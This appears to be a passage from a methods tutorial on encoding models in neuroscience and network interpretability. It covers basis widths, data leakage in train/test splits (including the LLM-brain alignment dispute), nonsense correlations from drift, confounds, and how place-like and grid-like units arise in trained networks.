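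Researchers who want to work backwards from responses have two safer options. Gardner and Liu recommend estimating the probability of each possible stimulus given the responses. In their simulations, this gave a single peak at the true orientation with either set of channels, and the width of the peak measured uncertainty about the stimulus. Researchers can also simulate the competing kinds of tuning and analyse the simulated data exactly as they analyse the real data. *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system* does this with EEG, comparing simulated neurons whose tuning widths differ between orientations with simulated neurons whose preferred orientations are unevenly distributed.

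In an artificial network, a researcher can read each unit's activation directly, so they don't need to infer its tuning from the combined activity of many units. The same problem would return if they inverted a model fitted to a whole layer and treated the width of the result as the tuning width of the individual units.

### Probability in the human brain

Whether researchers find a code can depend on the tuning curve they assume. Earlier brain-imaging studies looked for activity that rises or falls steadily with the probability of an event, and did not find it. Foucault, Bounmy and colleagues (2025), in *A non-monotonic code for event probability in the human brain*, allowed the curve to take almost any smooth shape. Twenty-six people watched sequences of two patterns, A and B, in four sessions of 420 stimuli each. The probability of A was between 0.1 and 0.9 and jumped to a new value at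 unpredictable moments. The candidate variable was an ideal observer's estimate of this probability from the stimuli so far, which agreed well with the estimates that participants occasionally reported.

The researchers compared two models, a straight line and a weighted sum of ten Gaussian bumps of width 0.04. They chose the number of bumps by simulation, then set the width so that the bumps' sum was nearly constant. They fitted both models on three sessions and tested them on the fourth. To check that a score depended on the particular sequence a person had seen, they compared it with scores for other sequences generated by the same rules.

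Fitting a straight line revealed no significant code for probability anywhere in the cortex, while fitting the bumps revealed one in several areas, most notably in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. For the observer's confidence in the estimate, the straight line worked well and the bumps revealed no additional regions. In simulations, the bumps detected both kinds of code, but the straight line missed curves that rise and fall.

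Among the locations that the bump model predicted well, 84% of the tuning curves for probability peaked away from the ends of the range, compared with 42% for confidence. A straight line already accounts for confidence, so many of its inner peaks are probably due to noise in a flexible fit. An inner peak in a single curve is therefore weak evidence, and the difference between the two variables is more convincing.

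The researchers also compared the patterns of activity for five ranges of probability. If the code is strongly non-monotonic, as with narrow tuning, the patterns for any two ranges should be about equally dissimilar. The patterns fitted this prediction in the five regions where probability was easiest to decode. In most of those regions, however, its advantage over the alternative, that patterns differ gradually more as the ranges get further apart, only approached significance.

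Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next stimulus is, may explain part of the result. It is highest at a probability of 0.5 and has the same value at 0.2 and 0.8, so a region that tracked entropy would have a curved response to probability. Foucault and colleagues included entropy as a control, but a model based on entropy could also explain the activity in parietal and precentral regions. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, probability explained the activity better than entropy did.

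### Learning the curves and comparing shapes

Instead of choosing bumps by hand, researchers can estimate the smoothness of the curve from the data. A Gaussian process assumes that a unit's activations at two values are more strongly correlated the closer those values are. The usual formula for this covariance is

α² exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

where α sets the size of the curve's variations and ℓ, the length scale, sets the distance over which they fade. This has the same form as the similarity derived above. Ridge regression on a dense row of Gaussian bumps of width s gives essentially the same predictions as a Gaussian process with ℓ = √2 s, so choosing a length scale amounts to choosing a basis width.

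*Manifold GPLVMs for discovering non-Euclidean latent structure in neural data* (Jensen, Kao and colleagues, 2020) extended this approach to cases where the variable is unknown. The model gives each moment or stimulus a position in a hidden space and each neuron a smooth tuning curve over that space, and estimates the positions and curves together. The researcher chooses the shape of the space, which can be a line, a plane, a ring, a sphere, a torus (the surface of a doughnut, with two circular coordinates) or the set of all rotations in three dimensions.

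The shape of the space determines which values count as neighbours. If direction is treated as a point on a line, its tuning curve can have a false break where a full turn ends. For a ring, Jensen and colleagues replace the squared distance d² with 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between two positions. This is almost the same as θ² for small angles, but it returns to zero after a full turn. For a torus, they sum this quantity over the two angles.

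Researchers can then choose between the shapes by comparing how well each predicts held-out activations. For a fair comparison, the model has to estimate the hidden position at each moment from some of the units and predict the activations of the others. If it used all the units to estimate the position, it could pick whichever position best fit the activations it was being tested on. In synthetic data, cross-validation identified the shape that had generated the activations. The model also recovered a ring from recordings of a fruit fly's ellipsoid body and part of a mouse's thalamus. Both areas were already known to track the direction the animal is facing, so a ring was the expected result.

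Researchers can't identify the variable from a ring alone, since head direction, time of day and month would all produce one. They still have to compare the hidden positions with measured quantities, or fit an ordinary encoding model with the suspected variable and test it on new data.

### Choosing the width inside the fitting data

Researchers can choose the basis width by cross-validation within the fitting data, just as they choose the ridge penalty. The folds should resemble the final test. For example, if the test withholds whole ranges of the variable, the folds should too, because a width that works between closely spaced values may fail across a gap.

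For a variable that runs from 0 to 1, the researcher might try widths of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and also a straight line. The spacing of the bumps should change with their width. Foucault and colleagues placed their bumps about 2.3 widths apart, so the bumps' sum is only about 8% lower midway between two centres than at a centre. If the spacing were four widths, no bump would respond strongly to some values of the variable.

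A penalty that suits one width can be far too strong for another, so the researcher has to cross-validate every combination of width and penalty. If units in the layer have different tuning widths, a single width will fit some better than others. Choosing a width for each unit avoids this but is unreliable with few samples. A compromise is to include broad and narrow bumps in the same model and give each set its own penalty, as in banded ridge regression. Where tuning widens along the variable, as it did for the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the bumps can widen too.

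If the best width is the narrowest one tried, the researcher should add narrower ones, as long as each bump still covers several samples. If some bumps would cover too few, the researcher needs more samples, though perhaps only where the values are sparse.

A simulation can show which tuning widths this procedure can detect. The researcher uses the variable's actual values to create artificial units with known widths and a realistic amount of unrelated variance, then runs the whole analysis on these units. If the analysis misses most artificial units with a width of 0.01 but finds those with a width of 0.05, a low score for a real unit is evidence against broad tuning but not against narrow tuning.

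## Which ways of sampling data produce false results?

The way a researcher collects examples and divides them between fitting and testing can create an apparent link between a variable and the activations, or hide a real one. For example, suppose an encoding model is tested on a sentence from the middle of a document after being fitted on the sentences around it. The sentence is new to the encoding model, but much of what determines the network's activations for it was already present in the fitting data. The encoding model can then do well on held-out data for the wrong reason, in which case the held-out data doesn't guard against overfitting.

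### Neighbouring examples in both sets

Suppose a researcher takes 20 sentences from each of 100 documents and asks whether a unit tracks the author's year of birth, which is different for every document. The unit responds to each document's style, which is unrelated to the year. Half of the variance in its activation is between documents and half is within them. The researcher gives each year its own column and splits the sentences at random, so each document has about 16 sentences in the fitting set and 4 in the test set. Because each year identifies a single document, the model can learn that document's average activation, and it reaches a held-out R² of about 0.47.

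A grouped split, which puts each document entirely in either the training set or the test set, exposes the error. The model has to predict activations for years that are not in the training set. If it predicts the average activation from the training document with the nearest year, R² is about −0.5.

Information can also leak between the fitting and test data because a language model's activations on each token depend on earlier tokens. If the boundary between the two falls inside a document, the first test activations still reflect text from the fitting set. Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, mentions clearing the context at the boundary as one of several stricter tests. Nastase also points out a less obvious leak through rescaling. Researchers often rescale each variable by its average and standard deviation, and they should compute both from the fitting data alone.

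### The dispute over language models and the brain

The best-documented case of leakage involves the other kind of encoding model, which predicts a person's brain activity from a language model's activations. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. The language model GPT2-XL did best, and on one data set it accounted for all the variance that could be explained given the noise. Models that predicted the next word better also predicted brain activity better, which the group took as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language.

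*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same recordings. In the larger experiment of the main data set, nine people read 96 passages of four sentences each, with one brain scan per sentence. The 2021 study had split the sentences at random, so most test sentences had neighbours from the same passage in the fitting set. Brain signals measured by fMRI change slowly, so neighbouring scans are similar regardless of the sentences' content.

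To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a baseline with no information about language. It gives each sentence its own column with a 1 in it, then spreads that 1 over neighbouring sentences in the same passage. Two sentences therefore get similar lists of numbers if they come from the same passage, and lists with nothing in common otherwise. Under random splits, this baseline predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. It also accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the larger experiment and 62.7% in the smaller one.

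Leakage also changed which layers looked best. Under random splits, GPT2-XL's early and late layers predicted brain activity best, but when the researchers kept passages whole, the middle layers did. The correlation between the two sets of layer scores was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Subtracting a constant from every score therefore can't correct for leakage.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge*, extended the analysis to dozens of models. They tested whether, among the 34 models that take context into account, those that predict the next word better also predict brain activity better. With random splits, the correlation was significant in 6 of 12 analyses. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories, they no longer found a significant correlation. The leakage was milder in recordings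 from electrodes on the brain's surface than in the two fMRI data sets.

Random splits have the advantage of letting the fitting set cover more topics. But Hadidi and colleagues say that the main data set has several passages on each topic, so a researcher can cover every topic in the fitting set without splitting any passage between the fitting and test sets.

Nastase reviewed a preprint of this work and agreed that the random splits had undermined the 2021 results, but warned readers not to dismiss the whole field, because many groups had always held out continuous stretches of data. One of these groups had found the correlation with next-word prediction in fMRI recordings from 100 people. The preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, claimed in its full title that these illusions "emerge from fragile methods". The published version says that spurious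 alignment "can emerge", and limits its conclusions to the three data sets. It found random splits in only one of 28 studies that used other recordings. After the correction, the three data sets no longer support the link with next-word prediction, but this doesn't settle whether the link exists.

### Two unrelated series that drift

Two quantities that both change slowly can appear related by chance, even over thousands of samples. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical 2021 demonstration in which Guido Meijer found that 70% of the neurons in recordings from mice correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. Even with fixed weights, a network's activations can drift over a long document as the subject changes, and so can many of the world variables being tested.

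A first-order autoregressive series is a simple model of drift. Each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise:

xₜ = 0.99 xₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Values *k* steps apart have a correlation of 0.99ᵏ, which takes about 69 steps to fall by half. Let y be a second series of the same kind, independent of x, with both scaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between them over a long recording is then roughly the average of the products xₜyₜ. Products *k* steps apart have a correlation of 0.99ᵏ × 0.99ᵏ = 0.9801ᵏ, so the variance of their average exceeds that of independent samples by a factor of

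1 + 2(0.9801 + 0.9801² + …) = (1 + 0.9801)/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 99.5

Ten thousand samples therefore carry about as much information on the correlation as 100 independent ones, so the effective sample size is about 100. The standard deviation of a chance correlation is about 0.1, but assuming independent samples would give 0.01. About one pair of series in twenty has a correlation above 0.2 or below −0.2 by chance.

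Splitting the data randomly into fitting and test sets does not expose the error, because nearly every test sample lies within a step or two of a fitting sample. The chance correlation therefore appears in both sets. A correlation of 0.2 gives an R² of 0.04 on the fitting data and about the same on the test data. Ten drifting variables together would explain about 10% of an unrelated unit's variance, compared with 0.1% for ten variables without drift.

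A blocked split holds out a continuous stretch, such as the last 2,000 samples. A chance relation in the first 8,000 usually doesn't continue there, so the average held-out R² is slightly below zero. But those 2,000 samples carry only about as much information as 20 independent ones, so a chance correlation of 0.2 between two series is common. Half the time it has the same sign as the chance correlation in the first 8,000, so a single blocked test can still give a positive score by luck.

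Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, tested several ways of splitting the data into training and held-out trials, using simulated sessions of 200 trials. The activity of ten neurons drifted independently of the animal's behaviour, and a regression was fitted to predict the behaviour from that activity. The table shows how often the held-out predictions beat a guess that ignored the neurons.

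| Split | Behaviour that switches between two states | Behaviour that drifts |
|---|---|---|
| Random trials | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks of consecutive trials | 54% | 92% |
| Fitting only on earlier trials | 1% | 61% |

The blocks were only 20 trials long and the drifts lasted much longer, so the fitting trials on either side of a block often contained information about what happened within it. Longer blocks with gaps around them would reduce this problem. These percentages show that a positive blocked score is weak evidence when both series drift. They are not the error rates of a significance test, because they count any improvement over the guess, however small.

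Harris recommends comparing the model's score with the scores from unrelated series that change just as slowly. If researchers generated the variable at random, they can generate many new sequences by the same rule, refit the model to each and check whether the real sequence scores higher. This works like a shuffle test but preserves the slow drift. If the variable comes from natural documents, they can pair each document's activations with the variable's values from another document. Harris advises using at least five recordings, which can be paired in 120 ways.

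A researcher with only one long recording can test a relation by shifting one series in time against the other. Harris took the middle of the behaviour series, compared it with the neurons' activity at the same time and at up to 19 steps earlier or later, and accepted a relation only if the unshifted match was the best of all 39. This gave false positives in fewer than 3% of simulations. The method assumes that at least one series has no consistent trend over the recording. Moving the end of a series round to its beginning creates a sudden jump that worsens the shifted matches, so the unshifted match looks too good by comparison.

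Researchers who study artificial networks can often avoid drift by giving the network thousands of sentences, each with a fresh context and a randomly chosen value of the variable.

### Neurons that seemed to track value

Drift may have led many studies to report falsely that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, track the value of an action, meaning the reward an animal expects from it. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated an animal that learned which of two actions brought more reward. They applied a common criterion, which counts a neuron as a value neuron if its activity is significantly related to exactly one of the two action values.

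The criterion identified 42% of the simulated neurons that really tracked a value, but it also identified 42% of those whose firing rates wandered at random, against slightly less than 10% expected by chance. The researchers then matched real recordings to simulated learning that the animals had never taken part in. The criterion classified 36% of cells from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of cells from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as value neurons. Doubling the number of trial blocks didn't help. The standard test wrongly treats trials as independent, so a weaker relation is enough to pass it as trials accumulate.

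Comparing each neuron with values from other sessions reduced false positives to the chance level. In earlier recordings from the rat basal ganglia, which include the striatum, this test cut the share of neurons classified as value neurons from 32% to 3.6%. The remaining neurons may still represent value, since the test detected only 29% of the genuine value neurons in the simulation. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* continued the dispute, but it agrees that slow fluctuations in both neural activity and values make such a representation hard to demonstrate.

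### Uneven coverage of the variable

R² depends on which values the researcher samples. Suppose a unit's activation equals a number plus unrelated variation with a variance of 1. If the sampled numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 10, their variance is 8.3 and the best possible R² is 8.3/9.3, or 0.89. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 2, their variance is 0.33 and the best possible R² is 0.25. The unit is the same in both cases, so a researcher who compared networks using scores from two corpora might mistake a difference in the range of numbers for a difference between the networks.

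An uneven sample can also hide an encoding model's failure on rare cases. Small numbers are much more common in ordinary text than large ones. Suppose 95% of the sentences mention numbers below 20, and the encoding model predicts their activations perfectly but can predict only the average activation for the other 5%. If the activations have the same average and variance in both groups, the overall R² is 0.95, even though the R² for the larger numbers is 0.

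The remedy is to sample each part of the range about equally often and report the error for each part separately. An even sample shows how the unit responds across the range, while a score on ordinary text shows how much of the unit's usual activity the variable explains. Selecting examples by the unit's activation, for instance by keeping only text that strongly activates it, distorts the sample in another way.

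### Variables that go together in one corpus

If two variables are correlated throughout a corpus, no way of splitting it into training and test data will remove the correlation. The unit that tracks sentence length is again an example. If length has a correlation of 0.8 with the number that a sentence mentions, a model that receives only the number has an R² of 0.64, whether the researcher holds out random sentences or whole documents. On a corpus where number and length are independent, the same fitted model's R² falls to −0.64, provided both variables keep the same mean and variance.

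In the second half of their critique, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons that tracked only the probability of choosing an action, in an animal that learned without computing any values. This probability is related to both values a researcher would infer from the animal's choices. Yet 38% of the neurons were significantly related to exactly one of these values and so counted as value neurons. Noise often kept the relation to the other value from reaching significance, and the criterion treated a nonsignificant result as proof of no relation.

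Unique variance can help when the researcher has measured both variables and they are not too closely correlated. It is more reliable to break the correlation in the inputs, for example by writing each sentence in a short and a long version and inserting every number into both. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* recommends the same approach for images. In its simulations, two systems that classified objects in qualitatively different ways looked alike when the image set contained such confounds.

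Token position is a particularly common confound because anything that accumulates through a text grows with it. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of occurring at each of 100 tokens, and we count how many times it has occurred so far. If we sample all positions equally, position explains about 88% of the variance in the count. An encoding model that predicts activations from the count would then have an R² of 0.88 for a unit that tracks only position. Comparing activations only at the fiftieth token would reduce the score to zero, since the unit's activation there is always the same.

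Comparing a trained network with an untrained one doesn't rule out position as an explanation, just as it doesn't rule out sentence length. A small self-published experiment from June 2026 on seven kinds of data included a check for position. Its author trained a transformer on logs of web requests and used a decoding probe to recover the number of large responses so far in a session. The probe scored 0.29 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one, and this gap fell to 0.22 under the strictest control for position. Position seems to explain some of the gap but not most of it. The evidence is weak because no network in the experiment had more than 13 million parameters and the author added the control after training the network.

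The 2021 study found that even untrained transformers predicted brain activity well, and suggested that their architecture might make them more brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues traced this result to position and length as well. The first-layer activations of an untrained GPT2-XL have a positive average, so their sum over a sentence grows with the sentence's length. The network's input also includes a code for each token's position. Sentence length and position together accounted for 98.4% of the brain variance that the untrained network explained in one experiment, and all of it in the other.

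However, removing everything that position predicts may also remove activity related to linguistic content. In the recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, activity at many sites rises through a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning. Hadidi and colleagues therefore leave open whether the signal that position predicts reflects position, linguistic content that changes with it, or both.

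### Choosing units and scoring them on the same data

If a researcher measures 768 units on 100 independent examples, and none of the units is related to the variable, the strongest correlation will usually still be above 0.3. Reporting that unit's correlation on the same examples makes a chance result look like a real relationship, because its expected correlation on new examples is zero. Discover's *"Voodoo Correlations" in fMRI* describes a controversy over a similar problem in brain imaging, which began when Vul argued that many of the correlations in social neuroscience papers were too high.

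The researcher should choose the unit on the fitting data and report its score on the held-out data, as de Varda and colleagues did with single units in language models. The same rule applies to choosing the ridge penalty, a layer or a way of averaging tokens. Hadidi and colleagues broke it by reporting whichever layer of each model scored highest on the test data. This probably favours models with many layers, such as GPT2-XL, which has 48. It makes their comparisons between models less certain, but it can hardly explain why simple features scored so close to GPT2-XL.

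Setting negative scores to zero can also inflate results. Feghhi and colleagues did this with R² values before averaging over voxels, to limit the influence of noisy voxels. If two voxels unrelated to the model score 0.1 and −0.1 by chance, their average is 0, but this step raises it to 0.05. Nastase objected to this practice in the later preprint, because strongly negative scores can also reveal faults in the analysis.

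### What each split can support

The right split depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Split | What the researcher holds out | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Single examples | The model predicts further examples from the same documents or recordings |
| Grouped | Whole documents, speakers or sessions | The model predicts new documents, speakers or sessions of the same kind |
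| Blocked | A continuous stretch, preferably with a gap around it | The score doesn't depend on close neighbours |
| Unseen-value | Some values of the variable, or a whole range | The fitted curve or formula extends to values outside the fitting data |
| New-domain | Material from a different source | The relation survives when other properties of the inputs change |

A random split is enough if every example is independent and the claim covers only inputs of the same kind. If examples are related, a researcher may need to combine splits. For example, withholding the numbers from 40 to 60 tests whether a formula extends to new values, but leakage may still inflate the score if sentences from the same documents are in both the training and test sets. Holding out whole documents as well tests whether the formula extends to new values in new documents.

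Low scores on the harder splits can also be misleading. A unit that responds to only a narrow range of values can fail a test on unseen values even though it encodes the variable perfectly, and a new domain may lower the score by changing only the scale of the activations.

Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, measured how much accuracy a model can lose when the test images differ from the fitting images. They recorded neurons in the visual cortex of seven macaques viewing a total of 8,233 different photographs, and predicted the responses from the activations of image networks. In one set of tests, they held out the quarter of the images with the highest contrast, saturation or another simple property, and compared the accuracy on those images with the accuracy on a random held-out quarter.

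The models kept between 20% and 66% of the squared correlation they achieved on the random quarter. The worst result came from highly saturated images. In another test, the researchers used an image network to measure each image's distance from a randomly chosen one. They fitted the models on the nearer images and tested them on two groups that were farther away. Accuracy fell on the closer of the two groups and fell further on the other.

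A random split therefore gives a poor estimate of how well these models predict responses to photographs unlike those in the fitting set. A linear model fitted without saturated images may have the wrong weights for them, so the drop doesn't show that the neurons follow different rules for those images. Part of the drop may also come from the narrower range of images in the test set, which can lower a correlation even when the model's errors are no larger.

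## Do units that respond to places show that a network maps space?

Some neurons in a rat's hippocampus are active mainly when the rat is in one part of a room. Physiologists described these place cells in 1971. Grid cells, found in the neighbouring medial entorhinal cortex in 2005, are each active at many places, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Researchers have since trained artificial networks on navigation and looked for units that behave like these cells. They usually average each unit's activity at every position, draw the result as a map, and score the map's shape. Checking whether position predicts the unit's activity on new data is a different test, and a unit can pass one and fail the other.

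### Activity maps and spatial information

To map a unit's activity, the researcher divides the floor into small square bins and records the unit while an animal or simulated agent wanders. The researcher then divides the unit's total activity in each bin by the time spent there. Without this occupancy normalisation, a unit with constant activation would appear most active wherever the agent spent the most time. The map is a tuning curve for position, with one value per bin. Researchers often smooth it by averaging each bin with its neighbours.

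A common score for place units is spatial information, measured in bits:

I = Σ pᵢ (rᵢ / r̄) log₂(rᵢ / r̄)

where pᵢ is the fraction of time the agent spends in bin i, rᵢ is the unit's average activation there, and r̄ is its average over the whole trajectory. Bins without activity add nothing. Suppose the agent visits all bins equally, and a unit is equally active in one eighth of them and silent elsewhere. In the active bins, rᵢ is eight times r̄, so the score is 1/8 × 8 × log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In general, a unit that is evenly active over a fraction f of the floor scores log₂(1/f).

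The formula measures how concentrated the activity is, but not whether it recurs. A unit that is active only once, in one of 100 equally visited bins, scores log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, more than twice the score of the unit with a reliable field. A unit that is equally active at ten random moments scores at least 3.3 bits, because its activity can fall in at most ten bins. Smoothing can make such chance activity look more like a real field. Spreading the single active bin evenly over a block of nine lowers the score to 3.5 bits but leaves a compact field on the map.

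Two checks show that this unit's high score comes from a single activation. The first shifts the unit's activity in time relative to the trajectory. This moves the active bin but leaves the score at 6.6 bits, so the real score is no higher than the shuffled ones. The second makes a map from the half of the recording that contains the activation and tests it on the other half. The map predicts activity in the same bin, but the unit is never active in that half.

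Spatial information also depends on the unit's baseline. If the unit with the 3-bit score has an activation of 1 in its field, adding 1 to its activation everywhere cuts the score to about 0.05 bits. An encoding model with a constant term would predict both versions equally well. The formula doesn't work for negative activations, which many artificial units have.

### How a grid score works

To look for a lattice, the researcher shifts a copy of the map by every distance and direction and correlates it with the original. For a triangular lattice, the correlation peaks at six shifts around the centre, each one lattice step long. The researcher then rotates this pattern of correlations and compares it with itself. If ρ₆₀ is the correlation after a turn of 60 degrees, the usual score is

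grid score = min(ρ₆₀, ρ₁₂₀) − max(ρ₃₀, ρ₉₀, ρ₁₅₀)

Suppose the correlation is 0.6 after turns of 60 and 120 degrees, −0.2 after 30 and 150, and −0.1 after 90. The score is then 0.6 − (−0.1) = 0.7. A square lattice matches itself after a 90-degree turn, so its score is negative.

A positive score doesn't guarantee a grid. If the correlations are −0.1 at 60 and 120 degrees and −0.6 at the other angles, the score is 0.5 even though the pattern doesn't match itself at any of these angles. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) points out that a unit with a triangular pattern can score highly even if the pattern doesn't repeat. It also mentions an earlier critique by Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who argued that the hexagonal patterns in a well-known navigation network were indistinguishable from smoothed noise.

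### Recent networks with place and grid units

Place-like units can appear in networks that never receive a position as input. In *Time Makes Space*, Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues (2024) simulated an agent wandering through a room where many sensory signals varied smoothly from place to place. They trained a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself, to reconstruct all the signals from a noisy, incomplete version. About 10% of its 1,000 hidden units were active, and about 80% of those had spatial information above 5 bits. If the agent visits every part of the room equally, a unit has 5 bits when it is evenly active over one thirty-second of the floor and silent elsewhere.

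The researchers recorded these maps with the weights frozen, on new trajectories through the same room. They repeated a 20-minute trial 20 times, so a single chance activation is very unlikely to have produced a field. After they trained the network in a second room and then retrained it in the first, the maps for the first room resembled the earlier ones. This is good evidence that the fields recur, but it doesn't measure how well position predicts each unit's activity.

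Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, obtained both place and grid units in one network. They trained 2,048 recurrent units to predict the agent's next sensory signals from incomplete current ones and its own movement. Each unit could only excite or only inhibit the others, roughly as neurons do. The researchers counted a unit as spatial if its spatial information exceeded 0.2 bits, a lenient threshold that a unit evenly active over 87% of the floor reaches. For a place unit, they also required fewer than three fields, with at least 35% of the activity in the largest. For a grid unit, they required at least four fields, positive correlations after rotations of 60 and 120 degrees, and a grid score above 0.3.

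By these criteria the network had 307 place-like and 58 grid-like units. Ten networks with different random seeds averaged 299 place-like units (standard deviation about 5) and 30 grid-like units (standard deviation about 19). Lowering the grid threshold to 0.1 raised the count in the first network from 58 to 542. Some of the added units had triangular patterns distorted near the walls, so the stricter threshold may miss real structure. But because the count changes ninefold with the threshold, it is a poor measure of how many grid units the network has.

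Wang and colleagues drew the 2026 maps during training as a running average over about 200 updates, with no separate test phase. Each map therefore combines many visits, but the researchers didn't use it to predict activity on trajectories left out of the average.

Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, trained a network to track its position and found place-like units in its output. They estimated the position from those units with a fixed formula inspired by place cells, so the training may have favoured localised activity from the start. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, found grid-like units in an LSTM that tracked an agent's movements. The highest grid scores rose as the network's errors fell during training, but this correlation doesn't show that the grid-like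 units caused the improvement. The researchers also switched off 20 units tuned to the distance between two agents, in a separate part of the model. This harmed distance predictions more than switching off 20 random units did, but it didn't test the grid-like units.

### Place-like units in networks that never navigate

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for spatial units in networks built to recognise objects. They took pictures in a virtual room from 289 locations, facing 24 directions at each, and gave the pictures to several image networks. Many units met criteria for place cells, head-direction cells (which respond to the direction an animal faces) or border cells (which respond near walls). Networks with random weights also had such units. The paper doesn't report grid-like units.

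Random weights can produce a place field because any unit with a threshold can respond to a single region if its inputs change smoothly with position. Suppose an agent walks round a circular track and its two sensory signals are the cosine and sine of its angle. A unit that is active only when the first signal exceeds 0.9 is active within about 26 degrees of one point, or 14% of the track. If the agent visits all angles equally, uniform activity there would score about 2.8 bits. In Wang and colleagues' account of their 2024 network, training turns the boundaries set by such thresholds so that they cut off useful parts of the sensory input, but a random boundary can also cut off a compact region by chance.

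Luo and colleagues also fitted linear decoders to the units. When fitted on 30% of the locations, the decoders recovered position, heading and distance to the nearest wall at new locations much better than chance, even from untrained networks. The researchers then removed the units with the highest spatial scores and refitted the decoders. This changed the errors little, about as much as removing the same number of random units. Removing the units with the largest decoder weights increased the errors more, but the remaining units still contained usable spatial information.

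This shows that the information is spread across many units, so the units with the clearest maps aren't essential for decoding. It doesn't show what place cells do in a navigating system, because these networks weren't navigating and refitting the decoder after each removal let it draw on the remaining units.

In the reviews that eLife published with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, one reviewer notes that the criterion for place units seems looser than those common in animal research. A field could cover up to half the room, which gives only 1 bit of information about location if activity is even across the field. Most of the tuned units also depended on heading, as a unit would if it responded to a particular view of the room. Another reviewer points out that spatial cells in rodents persist in darkness, which a purely visual account can't explain.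 The authors reply that they offer their networks as null models, not as models of the brain.

The result is useful as a null model. A navigation network should have more or better place units than an untrained image network that receives the same views, when both are judged by the same criterion. But the study didn't compare the null model with recordings from animals, so it doesn't show that real place cells are no better than the null model's units.

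Grid-like patterns can also come from a general learning method. *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells based on clustering models* (Mok and Love, 2019) applies a model of human concept learning, which groups similar inputs, to navigation tasks. The model produced both place-like and grid-like patterns, which Mok and Love attribute to the fairly uniform spread of inputs across the space. Evenly spread cluster centres tend to settle into a triangular lattice, so a grid-like pattern may reflect how the agent covered the room.

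### Why the training targets matter for grids

Path integration means updating an estimate of position from one's own speed and direction. Several groups had reported that networks trained to do this develop grid units, and some concluded that path integration explains why the brain has grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by training more than 11,000 networks in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide. They counted a network as having learned the task if its average position error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8. Most networks learned the task, but few had any such unit.

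What mattered was the form in which the network had to report its position. Grids didn't appear when the target was a pair of coordinates, or a distance and an angle. They also didn't appear when the target was a set of simulated place cells with Gaussian tuning curves. They did appear when each simulated cell had a peak surrounded by a ring of negative values. One way to build such a curve is to subtract a wide Gaussian from a narrow one:

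f(d) = a exp(−d²/2σ²) − b exp(−d²/2τ²)

where d is the distance from the cell's centre, σ and τ are the two widths, with τ larger than σ, and a and b are the heights.

Sorscher and colleagues had already proposed a theory of why the ring matters. It treats the targets as a sum of waves across the floor and predicts that the network's units develop patterns at the wavelengths with the most power. A plain Gaussian has most power in the longest waves, which don't form a lattice within the room. If the two Gaussians have equal volume, subtracting one from the other cancels the longest waves and leaves a peak at an intermediate wavelength. Doubling both widths doubles this wavelength. With τ = 2σ, it is about 6.5σ, or 65 centimetres for a σ of 10 centimetres.

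In the networks that formed grids, the grid spacing increased with the width of the targets. Schaeffer and colleagues object to treating the spacing as a prediction about the brain, because the programmer sets it by choosing that width. Almost every network also produced a single range of spacings, whereas the brain has separate groups of grid cells, each with a spacing roughly 1.4 times that of the next smaller group.

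The relative heights of the two Gaussians mattered just as much. Published descriptions of several grid models gave both the same height, but the code scaled each so that its values summed to one across the target cells. With equal heights and τ = 2σ, the wide Gaussian has four times the volume of the narrow one, so the longest waves dominate again. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the targets described in the papers, the networks developed no grids.

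They then did 1,086 runs with unequal heights in the range where the theory predicts a lattice. Only one had higher grid scores than the networks trained on the targets from the code, and two more runs with the same settings but different random seeds did not match it.

Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory predicts the failures with other targets, and that grids emerge reliably when the theory's conditions hold. The 1,086 runs are the main evidence against the claim that grids emerge reliably under those conditions. The two sides disagree less about the failures than the tone of the dispute suggests, because both accept that a network can integrate its path without grid units. They disagree about whether the special targets reveal a principle of the brain or were chosen to give the desired answer. Fiete says in the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural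 networks to the brain* (2022) that relaxing any of the requirements on the targets strongly reduces a network's ability to produce grids.

Real place cells don't match the targets well. They differ in the size, shape and number of their fields, and they have no ring of inhibition. The theory also assumes that the similarity between place-cell activity at two positions depends only on the distance and direction between them. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) tested this assumption in 320 recorded sessions and found that real place cells depart significantly from it.

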